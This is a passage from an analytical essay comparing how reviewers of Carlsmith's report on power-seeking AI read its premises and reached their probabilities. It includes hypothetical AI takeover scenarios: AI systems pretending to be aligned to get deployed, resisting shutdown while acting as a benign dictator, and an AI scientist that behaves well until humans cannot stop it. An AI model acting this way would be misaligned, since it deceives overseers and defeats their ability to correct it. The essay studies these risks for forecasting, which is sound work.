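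Carlsmith's test may not capture what Garfinkel meant. Garfinkel's main example of a planner is AlphaGo with its search procedure. If AlphaGo discards the results of a search after the game, it won't play the same position any better next time, so it fails Carlsmith's test. But it passes the test Garfinkel used in the same discussion, which is whether a system can reach a better decision when it has longer to think.

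Much of the dispute disappears if we avoid the word "planning". Carlsmith thinks a very deep network with frozen weights could choose an action by modelling the effects of its options, and Garfinkel finds this conceivable. Both would presumably agree that the network wouldn't choose better if it had more time. They may still disagree about whether training tends to produce networks that model their options in this way, which Garfinkel considered an open question.

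Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that the most relevant evidence about emergent planning would be models that perform dramatically better with more "time to think". Language models that reason in writing before they answer now often do better on hard problems when they can reason for longer. Their weights stay fixed as they reason, but each step can draw on the text of earlier steps. Garfinkel had thought that even basic feedback of this kind might allow planning to emerge. The leading models of 2026 may therefore count as planners on both concepts, though we can't infer from this which systems he had in mind in 2021.

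### Would Carlsmith's concept have changed Garfinkel's numbers?

Garfinkel's concept of an APS system was narrower than Carlsmith's. If he had used Carlsmith's concept and kept all his other beliefs, more systems would have counted as APS, so his 30% for Timelines and his 80% for Incentives could both have risen. Even raising Incentives from 80% to 100% would have multiplied his total by only 1.25.

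The effect on Timelines was probably small too, because Garfinkel expected feedforward networks to matter less than other kinds and discussed them mainly to separate the two concepts. Even if his concept of planning explained the whole difference between his 30% and Carlsmith's 65%, replacing his answer with Carlsmith's and keeping his later answers the same would raise his product from 0.41% to 0.88%, about a sixth of Carlsmith's.

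The effect on Alignment Difficulty could go either way. Garfinkel was more worried about systems that plan than about those that learn only from feedback. He suggested that a Bond villain who had to learn world conquest the way people learn to ride a bike would probably be caught before succeeding.

So in Garfinkel's view, the systems that Carlsmith's concept adds are the safer ones. Including them should lower his 15%, partly or wholly cancelling any rise in Timelines. Carlsmith also thinks Ben-planning brings extra dangers compared with the other kind of planning, because a system can change its policy without any new data.

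But Carlsmith also argued that a system might learn to plan by trial and error, and then plan something nobody had rewarded. He imagined developers training several Joe-planners that don't seek power, and then one whose better simulations show how useful power would be. If Garfinkel accepted this, he would have less reason to consider learned systems safe, and his 15% might rise. He would then have changed his mind about both what training can produce and what to call the result.

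Garfinkel and Carlsmith also disagreed about what counts as a single system. Garfinkel pointed out that the International Space Station is the work of thousands of people and many pieces of software, so a system that "fully automates" engineering might really be a large collection of separate models. He suggested a definition of APS systems that would exclude such loose networks. Carlsmith wanted to include them so that readers couldn't dismiss the whole problem by predicting that AI would be modular. But he agreed that it would be a mistake to predict Google's behaviour as though it were a very big human.

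Both were more optimistic about a world in which power-seeking emerges only when many models interact. Excluding such networks of models would therefore lower the Timelines figure and tend to raise the later ones. The total would fall only by the probability that the networks themselves cause a catastrophe.

Garfinkel's simpler definition of an APS system would also have excluded some systems and added others. He proposed to count any system that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith had two reservations. The definition would exclude a system that could no longer gain much power because everyone had strengthened their defences, whereas Carlsmith had tied "advanced" to the world of 2021 so that such a system could still count. Garfinkel's definition would also include systems that can generate plans but don't use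 them to pursue objectives, which Carlsmith preferred to leave out.

### The couch potato

Garfinkel was also uneasy about the word "objectives". He asked readers to imagine a couch potato who mostly plays video games at home and considers going to the gym before deciding to stay in. This person makes plans and understands what power can do, so they meet the planning and strategic-awareness parts of the definition. But few people who read about strategically aware agents pursuing objectives would think of someone like this.

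Garfinkel thought the language makes readers imagine something active and single-minded. Alignment then sounds like strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object and trying to keep it still, when one misplaced rocket would send it flying. He didn't think a couch potato's habits depend on such a delicate balance. He said he wasn't disputing any explicit claim in the report, but that his worry helped explain why its discussion of alignment hadn't convinced him.

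The rockets and the couch potato both illustrate systems that fit the same definition, so switching between them gives no reason to change Timelines. A reader who has the rockets in mind will probably give a higher figure for Alignment Difficulty, and with no lower Timelines figure to offset it, their total will rise too. Carlsmith noticed the same effect when he compared his vocabulary with Garfinkel's. He wrote that if we talk about "policies" or "behavior", it seems possible to push a system in any direction, and world conquest is just one unlikely result, whereas if we talk about objectives, power-seeking looks more like the default.

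Carlsmith accepted that a couch potato is an agentic planner, but pointed out that most couch potatoes would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so they do seek power when it takes little enough effort. He thought it would be harder to build a couch potato that also greatly outperforms humans at science, strategy and persuasion, since such a system might be able to gain many kinds of power with little effort. He conceded that some excellent scientists are quite like couch potatoes. Both men could estimate whether a system would stay unambitious as its abilities grew without using the word "objectives", and their estimates would probably differ.

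### Soares's "Scary systems"

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares said he would use his own concept of "AI systems worth worrying about" rather than contort his thinking to fit Carlsmith's. He expected this to go mostly fine but thought it might explain some of their apparent disagreement. His concept covers AI systems that think long and deeply enough to reach "the Scary Stuff", such as nanotechnology that could kill everyone. He meant something like an alien mind, so he excluded human minds emulated on computers and people with genetically enhanced intelligence.

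Soares called this concept broader than Carlsmith's. It is broader on planning, since he suspected that he considered planning a much weaker condition than Carlsmith did, but it sets a higher bar for capability.

He explained his view of planning with an example about protein design. In it, developers who want to build tiny machines train a model to predict how proteins interact. They score it on the average squared error in the positions of all the atoms. Most of those atoms are moving about in the middle of an enormous enzyme, and only a couple are at the binding site, where the reaction that matters would happen. Training therefore goes almost entirely toward predicting atoms that are irrelevant to the design.

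Soares concludes that a system able to design a working machine must somehow focus on what the machine will do in the world, and he calls this planning in pursuit of an objective. He cares little whether the system can act directly or only produces schematics for people to build. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require direct action either and can include systems that only answer questions.

Carlsmith was "pretty sympathetic", as long as the planning involved would let a system recognise the value of power. He wondered whether an AI system could design nanotechnology by something closer to instinct, the way squirrels hide nuts for the winter without taking other steps that might help them survive. Soares agreed that this would be the best way known to save the world if it were possible, but he didn't expect it to be possible.

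They seemed even closer on strategic awareness. Soares thought that the AI systems likely to kill everyone would probably have it, but that a system people used to end the danger from other AI might or might not. Carlsmith replied that he was "not sure there's actually any disagreement here", because he had designed the concept for the dangerous systems.

Soares's broad concept of planning may partly explain why he gave Incentives 100% in the six-premise version. If nearly any system that can do valuable work counts as a planner, much of Carlsmith's doubt about rival designs no longer applies. Raising Carlsmith's 80% to 100% would take his overall estimate from 5.1% to 6.4%.

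The higher bar for capability has the opposite effect on Timelines. Carlsmith noticed that Soares's 85% seemed to be for a system that could easily kill everyone with nanotechnology, and said he was open to betting on it. With Carlsmith's lower bar, Soares's figure would have been the same or higher. Suppose it had risen to 95%, and that he expected no catastrophe in the extra cases, where only weaker systems are feasible by 2070. The product of his answers to the remaining premises would fall from about 90% to 81%, and his total would stay at 77%.

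Soares suspected that his substitution had moved some of the disagreement from one premise to another. He was nearly certain that deployed misaligned systems would be catastrophic, perhaps because he was imagining scarier systems than Carlsmith was. In that case, he wrote, more of their disagreement belonged under the premise about alignment and deployment. This would change the log shares but wouldn't bring the totals closer. Changing the definition alone would reduce Soares's 77% to 5% only if more than nine in ten of the catastrophes he expects involved systems that aren't APS in Carlsmith's sense. That is hard to reconcile with his expectation that the systems likely to kill everyone would be highly capable and strategically aware.

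### Requests for clearer definitions

Other reviewers besides Thorstad also had questions about planning or strategic awareness. According to the published summary, Lifland wanted a clearer explanation of strategic awareness, and Anonymous 2 was hesitant about the definition of APS systems. The summary doesn't record how any of them settled these questions before giving an estimate.

Their questions were reasonable, because Carlsmith says that strategic awareness comes in degrees. Roughly, a system has it if it makes plans using a model of the world good enough to answer certain questions about as well as a human can. One of his example questions is what would happen if the system tried to stop people from turning it off. A system that understood laboratories and budgets but knew little about governments would be hard to classify. A reader who excluded it should give a lower figure for Timelines,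 and probably higher ones for the premises about harm.

We can set an upper limit on how much a looser definition would have raised Lifland's and Thorstad's products through Timelines and Incentives. If Lifland had become certain of both premises and kept his later answers the same, his product would have risen from 30% to 51%. With the same changes, Thorstad's would still have been under 0.0002%. Thorstad's very low figures are for later premises, and a better definition of planning wouldn't by itself answer his objection to instrumental convergence. We can't set a similar limit for Anonymous 2, because that reviewer's Timelines answer is ambiguous.

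In a later essay, Carlsmith divided the kind of agency that matters into four conditions. A system must be able to search for plans and choose between them, and that planning must actually produce its behaviour in the case at hand. It must also stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and its search must include plans for gaining power in ways that people didn't intend. A language model might meet the first condition but not the second, if it can plan but something else produces its output. None of the four requires a system's policy to change, so Garfinkel's objection to frozen networks would not apply to the list as written. If the form had asked about each condition separately, a reviewer who doubted only one could have said which.

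## Did they mean the same thing by damage, disempowerment and catastrophe?

The last three premises are that misaligned systems cause over a trillion dollars of damage, that their power-seeking goes on to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that this disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe. Only the first of these includes a number, which turned out to be less helpful than it looks.

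### A trillion dollars of what?

For comparison, Carlsmith listed the costs of some disasters in 2021 dollars. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, Chernobyl about $770 billion, and Covid-19 about $16 trillion in the United States alone. The High-Impact Failures premise sets a threshold of $1 trillion, or roughly six Katrinas. The damage can accumulate over years, because the premise counts the total from all the systems involved and sets no deadline other than 2070. AI systems that stole $50 billion a year, about a third of the cost of Katrina, would reach the threshold in twenty years.

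Garfinkel complained that the sum leaves unclear what kind of damage a reviewer should imagine. He told Open Philanthropy that it could be wrecked infrastructure, a financial crash, a pandemic, a policy that slows economic growth, the collapse of a valuable company or costly political unrest. Some of these require much more frightening kinds of misalignment than others. A reviewer who pictures an engineered pandemic has more reason to expect disempowerment to follow than one who pictures a bad economic policy. Garfinkel therefore wanted to skip the premise and estimate disempowerment directly.

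Skipping it would usually make no difference to the total. If permanent disempowerment always involves at least a trillion dollars of damage, then, given the first three premises,

P(damage) × P(disempowerment | damage) = P(disempowerment).

The right-hand side doesn't include damage, so the product doesn't depend on how much damage a reader has in mind. Garfinkel's 50% and 30% multiply to 15%. If he had pictured $10 trillion of damage instead and thought it half as likely, his 50% would have been 25%. That 25% would still include every future that ends in disempowerment, so his next answer should rise to 60%, which keeps the product at 15%.

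Soares suggested a damage threshold of $10 trillion, remarking in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that a trillion "is not all that huge a number these days". The change would hardly affect his own answers, because he thought few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone.

The equation fails if AI systems can disempower humanity without doing a trillion dollars of damage, and Carlsmith gave different answers about this. He told Soares that basically any story of existential catastrophe implies the damage. But he conceded to Garfinkel that AI systems might outgrow human institutions by running a successful economy of their own and then going to space much faster than humans. Garfinkel's list of possible damage includes nothing like this. The two answers are consistent if damage includes everything humans miss out on. A reader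 who counts only destruction and lost income would have to leave this scenario out of the six-premise argument, which would lower their total.

Optimistic reviewers could also apply their optimism to different premises. According to the published summary, Anonymous 1 expected warning shots (early, smaller failures) and the responses to them to prevent high-impact failures. This reviewer gave 10% for High-Impact Failures and 90% for Disempowerment. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 65% for High-Impact Failures, because damage on the scale of climate change seemed quite plausible to him, and applied his optimism to Disempowerment instead. Both expected people to correct the problem, but Anonymous 1 expected this to happen before the damage reached a trillion dollars.

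### Which futures count as disempowerment?

In a footnote, Carlsmith wrote that the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment seemed less ambiguous than the separate premises. Garfinkel thought disempowerment was the idea that most needed clarifying. He was confident that it covered futures in which AI systems kill humans off, imprison them, or severely persecute them under a government that takes no human input. He didn't know whether Carlsmith mainly had these futures in mind, or what else would qualify.

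Carlsmith replied on Garfinkel's form for Open Philanthropy that they were close to what he had in mind. He also included futures in which humans aren't persecuted but lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their goals, especially on the cosmic scale he thought would otherwise be possible. His test was how much influence humans have over the future, weighted by resources, compared with what they could have had.

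This makes "disempowerment" a broad term. Suppose everyone lives comfortably on Earth, with as much personal freedom as today, while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would have lost nearly all the resources it could have had, though daily life would be little worse. Garfinkel described a similar case, in which an AI system behaves like a benign dictator. It acts as though it cares about human welfare and inequality but resists being shut down. He wasn't sure that this would disempower humanity if the typical person were still about as free as now. Carlsmith was inclined to say it wouldn't, as long as humans could still direct "tons of resources" as they wanted.

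Garfinkel's most difficult example was *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson about a society run by "ems", human minds emulated on computers. Garfinkel suggested imagining that developers had created the ems through very good imitation learning, in which an AI system learns to copy human behaviour. He could see a case both for and against saying that humanity had been unintentionally and permanently disempowered in this society.

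Carlsmith assumed that the ems had nearly all the power, and said that whether this disempowered humanity depended first on whether ems are human. He tends to count literal emulations of people as human in the sense that matters here, so their rise to power need not disempower humanity. If they aren't human, it matters how intentional the transition was. Ordinary people might make one voluntary, mutually beneficial deal with the ems after another until the ems ran everything, even though most people wouldn't have wanted this on reflection. Carlsmith called this an edge case for his definitions, but thought it could well come up in practice, and not only with ems.

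His answer fits Hanson's original society better than Garfinkel's version. A system that has learned to imitate people isn't a literal emulation of anyone, so in Garfinkel's version a reader can't rely on the first part of the answer and has to decide how intentional the transition was.

According to the summary, Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that humans would voluntarily give AI systems power. The premise covers only disempowerment that results from misaligned power-seeking, so a reader who expects most transfers of power to be voluntary might give the premise a low probability while still expecting humans to end up with very little power. The summary doesn't connect this point to Levinstein's 50%.

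Garfinkel also asked whether disempowerment could happen piecemeal, with some systems taking away a little human agency one year and others a little more the next. Carlsmith thought it could, but he was more optimistic that people would notice a slow process and coordinate to stop it. He gave most weight to two faster routes. In one, a subset of AI systems gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways within a few years, without a coordinated rebellion.

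These uncertainties made it hard for Garfinkel to choose a number, but they can't explain much of the difference between his estimate and Carlsmith's. If he had raised his 30% for Disempowerment to Carlsmith's 40% and kept his other answers, the product of his answers would have risen from 0.41% to 0.54%. A broader definition of disempowerment that included more comfortable futures should also have lowered his answer on Catastrophe.

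### One system or many?

Aschenbrenner gave Disempowerment 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure. He told Open Philanthropy that people already live among powerful agents with bad or misaligned aims, such as China and Amazon, and that competition generally keeps them in check. He argued that by the time anyone builds APS systems, other advanced AI will be widespread and will help people contain a system that causes havoc. He thought arguments about an AI too clever to contain tend to assume "foom", a sudden leap in ability that puts one system far ahead of everyone else.

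Carlsmith replied that his main concern didn't require a very rapid jump in AI capability or a single dominant AI system. Humans could lose power to many AI systems that compete with one another, if humans can no longer compete with any of them. He compared this to the position of chimpanzees, which are disempowered relative to humans as a whole even though no single human has taken over the world and human institutions often hold each other in check. He also imagined evenly matched AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might restrain one another, but the future would still be devoted to maximising clicks.

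The wording supports Carlsmith. The premise is that power-seeking will scale "in aggregate", and he explains in his chapter on correction that humans could lose out to one AI system or to many. Aschenbrenner repeatedly wrote about an AI "taking over the world", which suggests that he was at least partly judging a narrower claim.

But he did imagine people gradually giving control to many different AIs, and objected that these would all have to fail in a similar way and work together to deceive people from the beginning. He could believe this about how disempowerment could happen even if he read the premise correctly.

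Carlsmith answered that APS systems can all be misaligned without cooperating, because if nobody has worked out how to align them, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. He also expected a lot of deception, but not a plan coordinated among all the systems from the start.

We can distinguish readers who misread the premise from those who doubted it by asking about the risk without using the word "disempower". How likely is it that humans, using all the tools they control, will permanently lose the ability to compete with misaligned AI systems, even if those systems also compete with each other? Readers who had been counting only a takeover by one system should give this a higher probability than they gave the original premise, but readers who think rivalry between AI systems will keep humans competitive have no reason to raise their estimate.

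Aschenbrenner gave reasons of the second kind. He expected specialised AI systems to provide "ample" firepower, including very advanced defences against hacking, and he didn't think it would be very hard to tell one AI system to fight another. Carlsmith doubted this. He thought APS systems might well beat specialised ones at tasks that help a system gain power, because they can plan and understand their situation. He also thought that people who set one misaligned system against another would need to control it well enough to get the kind of fighting they wanted, and would be tempted to give it more resources and autonomy so that it would win.

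Carlsmith described two ways for humans to stay competitive. They could build aligned APS systems that match the misaligned ones, or rely on other advantages, such as cybersecurity, control of computing hardware and existing military forces. By this point in the argument, reviewers have already assumed that aligned systems are much harder to build, so the first option is less likely to be available. Carlsmith expected the second to be "a temporary fix if it works at all", and suspected that this was the main source of their disagreement, which rewording the premise wouldn't resolve.

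As a rough upper limit, correcting the misreading would double Aschenbrenner's total from 0.52% to 1.04%, about a fifth of Carlsmith's. This assumes that the misreading explains the whole difference between his 20% and Carlsmith's 40%. The real effect was probably smaller, because much of his argument concerns human competitiveness.

### Would it be a catastrophe?

Next to his 20%, Aschenbrenner noted that he was mostly counting "catastrophic" disempowerment and leaving out subtle misalignment. The last premise is that the disempowerment would be a catastrophe, so his note, taken literally, would make his next answer close to 100%, but he gave 50%.

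His general comments to Open Philanthropy suggest a more consistent interpretation. He had two reasons to think that a world run by AI might not be so bad. First, people would try hard to stop a badly misaligned system, so any system they failed to stop would probably be only subtly misaligned. Second, AI might have better values than humans. He argued that evolution, a "dumb optimization algorithm", still produced human morality, so training might do the same for AI. He took off 50% for the second reason. If he had already used the first when he restricted what counted as disempowerment, his 50% for Catastrophe doesn't count the same doubt twice.

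Excluding Anonymous 2's, the answers on Catastrophe in the published summary range from 50% to 98%. Soares's off-the-cuff figure was 100%, so the highest answer is only twice the lowest. Kokotajlo and Thorstad both gave 98%, although the product of Kokotajlo's answers to all the premises is about two million times Thorstad's. Someone can think AI is very unlikely to take power from humans and still be almost certain that losing power to it would be terrible.

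The lower answers look largely like judgments of value. Carlsmith loosely followed the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically have. He also told readers they could substitute their own definition. Two people could therefore agree on everything that would happen after an AI takeover and still disagree on whether the premise was true.

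Aschenbrenner's example was an AI that aims to "maximize GDP". It understands what GDP is and doesn't manipulate the statistics, but it might neglect opera because it doesn't see the intrinsic value of culture. He thought such an AI might do better than present-day society, for example by making space colonisation more likely. He compared the most likely kind of AI takeover to a win for a political party one doesn't support.

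Carlsmith guessed that he wouldn't like the GDP-maximising world very much, partly because he expected GDP to stop tracking human welfare when pursued to an extreme. But he noted that Aschenbrenner seemed more pessimistic than he was about human civilisation and the values of most people today, and he granted that enough such pessimism can change how much seems to be at stake.

Tarsney's 80% also seems to involve a moral judgment. According to the summary, he found it plausible that in futures where AI systems disempower humans, humans should have given them power but didn't. Garfinkel, who gave 75%, made this argument more fully. He suggested that people might enslave AI systems, or keep their numbers far below the moral ideal, and might never agree to give up power. In that case, he argued, it could be morally desirable for people to lose power by accident.

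Carlsmith accepted in his report that sharing power with AI might ultimately be right, but he wanted humans to choose it knowingly. He defined existential catastrophe in terms of the value of the future and didn't mention choice, so readers have to decide how bad it is for humans to have even a good outcome forced on them.

Reviewers could differ here in how they read the definition as well as in their values, because it doesn't specify what to compare the AI-run future with. Carlsmith noted in a footnote that Ord had left this open, and left it open himself. Suppose the best future open to humanity is worth 100, the future we should expect without an AI takeover is worth 10, and the future under AI is worth 8. The takeover destroys 92% of the value compared with the best future, but only 20% compared with the expected one, which is hardly drastic. Aschenbrenner compared AI rule with human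 society as it is, which is closer to the second comparison. His pessimism about humanity matters much less under the first, because a takeover would still take away humanity's chance at the best future, even if humanity would probably have wasted it.

Whether these differences come from values or definitions, they have little effect on the overall probabilities. If everyone had given Carlsmith's 95%, Aschenbrenner's overall probability would have risen from 0.52% to 0.99%, Garfinkel's from 0.41% to 0.51%, and Tarsney's from 3.5% to 4.2%.

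### Anonymous 2's last answer

Taken literally, Anonymous 2's answer for Catastrophe means that if AI permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity, the chance of an existential catastrophe would be far below 0.1%. The next-lowest answer is Aschenbrenner's 50%. The published summary marks Anonymous 2's figure as a possible misinterpretation of the premise, but doesn't explain what the mistake might have been.

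Suppose we replace it with Carlsmith's 95%. We can't calculate a new total, because Anonymous 2 gave no figure for Alignment Difficulty and only limits for several other premises. But we can calculate the highest total their answers allow. The table uses their 50% for Incentives and 100% for any premise not mentioned in the first column.

| Assumption | Highest total with Catastrophe at 0.1% | Highest total with Catastrophe at 95% |
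|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment is 1% | 0.0005% | 0.475% |
| Disempowerment is 0.1% | 0.00005% | 0.0475% |
| Disempowerment is 1% and Timelines is 1% | 0.000005% | 0.00475% |

The replacement multiplies the total by at least 950, so this one answer could account for almost three powers of ten. But the total stays below half a percent, because Anonymous 2 put Disempowerment "far below 1%". It could even stay under their original 0.001%. For example, if by "far below 1%" they meant one in a hundred thousand, the new total would be at most 0.000475%.

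The change also wouldn't narrow the published range, because Thorstad's 0.00002% is the lowest figure in it. It wouldn't affect the log shares, which already exclude Anonymous 2. The low figure for Disempowerment would still need explaining. The closest the summary comes to a reason is Anonymous 2's suggestion that human misuse of AI might provide the warning shots and prompt people to correct the problem.

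## Which disagreements remain when the wording is held fixed?

The easiest way to hold the wording fixed is to look at one person's estimates. Carlsmith pointed out that one person can keep a single interpretation in mind even if different people don't share one. His own uncertainty therefore shows how much estimates can vary when differences in interpretation contribute little or nothing.

### One reader, from 0.1% to 40%

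Carlsmith tested his 5% estimate by putting in low-end and high-end figures for the premises, and got totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, a factor of 400. He doesn't list the figures he tried, but they needn't have been extreme. Someone who gives every premise 86% gets a total of 40%, and giving every premise 32% brings it down to 0.1%.

This range is wider than the 108-fold gap between Kokotajlo's and Garfinkel's products. It contains the products of seven of the nine reviewers who gave all six figures, and Kokotajlo's 43.5% is only just outside it. Thorstad's product is about 4,500 times lower than the bottom of the range. So apart from Thorstad's, the reviewers' estimates could differ as much as they do even if nobody misread the premises, though this doesn't prove that nobody did.

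Most of the doubts in Carlsmith's section on probabilities are about the world. He thought that training systems hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before deployment. But a system that cared enough about the future to want to be deployed might pretend to be aligned. He also expected some developers to be much less careful than others, and was pessimistic about international coordination.

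Two of his doubts concerned the argument as a whole. It seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also expected his judgment to be distorted because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. Doubts like these can shift a reviewer's estimates for several premises in the same direction.

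The full range exaggerates how unsure he was, because it comes from raising or lowering the probabilities of the premises together. When he sampled from a range of probabilities for each premise, the totals varied less, although he noted that this method missed some correlations. His central estimate still moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. That tenfold difference is about half the gap between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel on a logarithmic scale. Part of the spread between reviewers might therefore come from similar day-to-day changes in their own estimates.

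Carlsmith isn't a perfect control, since he worded some premises in more than one way and his reading of them may have shifted. He also assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% to the premises in a three-premise version of the argument, which multiply to 4.6%. This is close to his original total, but he had tried to keep his answers consistent.

Rohin Shah wrote about Carlsmith's report in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. His estimate is a more independent comparison because he chose his numbers without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided he had been too low on one premise and moved to about 4%. He attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies, and called that difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. The two could still have reached similar totals while reading some of the premises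 differently.

By May 2022, Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10%. The premises hadn't changed, so this looks like a change of belief. Raising his probability for Disempowerment from 40% to 78% would have been enough by itself to push the estimate above 10%, and he had told Soares he might revise that probability.

But his two totals may not cover the same scenarios. The 5% excludes power-seeking catastrophes in which a premise is false, for which he would have added a percentage point or two. The "overall probability" in his 2022 note may include them. If it does, his estimate rose from 6% or 7% to above 10%, and may not have doubled.

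### Timelines

Answers on Timelines ran from Wallace's 10% to above 99% from Anonymous 2. Without that ambiguous answer, the highest was Anonymous 1's 90%.

The wording left room for different readings. Carlsmith admitted that his standard for advanced capabilities was imprecise and said readers could use a more precise one, or even choose a different milestone of AI progress. His own 65% estimate drew partly on forecasts of other milestones. A model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra gave a probability of more than 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070, and the median forecast on the public site Metaculus for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2038.

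Suppose two readers have the same beliefs about progress, but one applies a stricter standard and has in mind a system that takes ten years longer to build. Their answers differ only by the probability that the easier system first becomes feasible in the 2060s. Carlsmith gave APS systems a 20% chance by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2070. If we spread the other 45 points evenly over those forty years, each decade gets about 11, so someone with his beliefs and the stricter standard would answer about 54%. They would answer 10% only if the system they had in mind took more than forty years longer to build.

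Aschenbrenner's 25% may partly reflect a stricter reading. He told Open Philanthropy he would put a substantially lower probability on APS systems than on human-level AI in general, because strategic awareness seemed much harder to achieve than a human-level language model. He was thinking of long-range planning good enough to deceive people throughout extensive testing and use. He also found the line between agentic planning and strategic awareness "a bit fuzzy".

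Carlsmith's definition doesn't require a system to have long-term objectives, let alone to deceive anyone for years. But he agreed that APS systems would be more advanced than human-level language models, so some of the gap may also come from Aschenbrenner's belief that they would be much harder to build. Someone with Carlsmith's beliefs would reach 25% only by using a standard that adds about 35 years.

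Kokotajlo and Carlsmith cleared up a misunderstanding about timelines and still disagreed. In the comments under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, they discussed how much more computation than developers used in 2020 would be enough to build such systems. Kokotajlo had argued that anyone who puts 80% on a trillion times as much being enough should put at least 40% on a million times as much. Carlsmith admitted that he had read this "wrongly, and too quickly", as a general rule about halving probabilities. His own figures were 65% for a trillion times and 25% for a million times, and Kokotajlo accepted that these were compatible with what he had meant.

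That left Kokotajlo with a 50% chance of APS systems by 2030 and Carlsmith with 20%. Carlsmith suspected that they differed mainly over whether steady improvement on tests would lead to APS systems at all. He quoted a finding from a paper on Gopher, a large language model, that greater size helped less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense.

The form asked about 2070, and Kokotajlo's answer was only 1.2 times Carlsmith's (77% against 65%). For 2030, his estimate was 2.5 times Carlsmith's. An early arrival of advanced AI could still affect the later premises by leaving less time to prepare. Soares said in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that most of humanity's chance of survival came from having more time than he expected, and that he would be much more optimistic if AGI came after 2070.

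Soares gave 85% partly because AI had overcome most of the obstacles experts used to name, such as image recognition and Go. The remaining ones seemed vague to him. Carlsmith replied that progress can be impressive and still leave most of the work undone. For example, he thought we might be less than halfway to emulating a human brain after fifty years of neuroscience.

When Carlsmith pressed Soares for remaining obstacles, Soares said that certain kinds of theorem-proving would come "just before the end". AI systems now prove conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. If that is the kind of theorem-proving he meant, his test suggests that AGI is close.

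At least one reviewer has changed his mind since 2021. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and he expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. AGI isn't the same milestone as an APS system, and in 2021 he had expected APS systems to come later than human-level AI. Even so, his 2021 estimate of a 25% chance of APS systems by 2070 is hard to reconcile with expecting superintelligence by 2030. If he had put that chance at 95% and kept his other figures, his total would have risen from 0.52% to 2.0%.

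Agreeing about Timelines wouldn't bring the reviewers very close together. If Kokotajlo and Garfinkel had both answered 100% and kept their figures for the later premises, Kokotajlo's product would still be 42 times Garfinkel's.

### Warning shots, sudden progress and time

Soares doubted that even a very costly AI accident would make society change course. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he called the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics, and bet that the world still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. If governments couldn't stop a few academics, he saw little hope of them restraining large businesses with a profitable technology. Carlsmith found the example "fairly compelling", but pointed to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters.

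Carlsmith then proposed a case in which a rogue AI system crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a bioweapon. It kills 50 million people before humans stop it, partly by turning off the entire internet. He could readily imagine research bans afterwards, and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing clusters.

Soares agreed that this might be enough to change things, but he didn't expect it to happen, because he thought a system able to do that much damage could probably kill everyone. Once they were considering the same event, they disagreed less about how people would react than about whether people would have a chance to react.

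This belief depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Soares expected small improvements in the quality of a system's thinking to cause large jumps in what it can do. For example, someone who is 90% of the way to understanding how to build nanomachines can't build machines with 90% of the effect. He also thought he could achieve things with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't with a million hours by six-year-olds.

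Carlsmith wasn't convinced by the nanomachine example, because early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and improved gradually until they could cross the Atlantic. He found the comparison with six-year-olds more persuasive, and thought that making a model ten times larger might produce a similar jump.

If dangerous abilities arrive gradually, people have more time to correct mistakes. Carlsmith expected alignment research to become steadily more useful as systems improved, with increasing help from AI tools. Soares thought AI's contribution to AI research might determine whether the final period lasted three months or three years, but that its length mattered much less than how well prepared people were when it began.

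Carlsmith's main guess was that he was more optimistic than Soares on many separate questions, and that these differences added up. Their figures largely support this. The product of Soares's quick estimates for the six premises is 13 times Carlsmith's. On a log scale, Disempowerment accounts for the largest share of that gap, at 33%, followed by Alignment Difficulty at 31%, and the other four premises make up the rest.

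Soares also believed that some common cause connects the premises. Carlsmith could think of candidates, such as very rapid progress or general incompetence, but saw little connection between how hard alignment is and how well society responds. Because of this disagreement, they would give different conditional probabilities even if the premises were perfectly clear.

### Is power-seeking a natural failure?

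Garfinkel had a more basic doubt about whether power-seeking is a natural failure at all, which he illustrated with his example of exploding trousers. He also gave Open Philanthropy the example of a self-driving toy car to challenge the argument that AI systems will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

The car first decides whether to turn on its engine. If it does, it can change speed at each later step. With ten possible changes at each of five steps, there are 100,000 ways to behave with the engine on and one with it off. For almost any goal concerning the car's movements, turning on the engine is best. But if people consistently penalise the car for doing so, it should quickly learn to keep the engine off. Allowing twenty changes at each step raises the number of options to 3.2 million without making it harder to teach the car to keep the engine off.

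So we can't tell how difficult it is to train a system not to seek power by counting the goals that power would serve. Carlsmith thought the example was useful, but it leaves out planning, which was central to his worry. He imagined training an AI scientist that comes to care about learning as much science as possible. It realises that it will learn more if it behaves well until people can no longer stop it. The trainers then reward its good behaviour and never see the power-seeking they meant to penalise. He admitted that this was "a pretty specific kind of story" and said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

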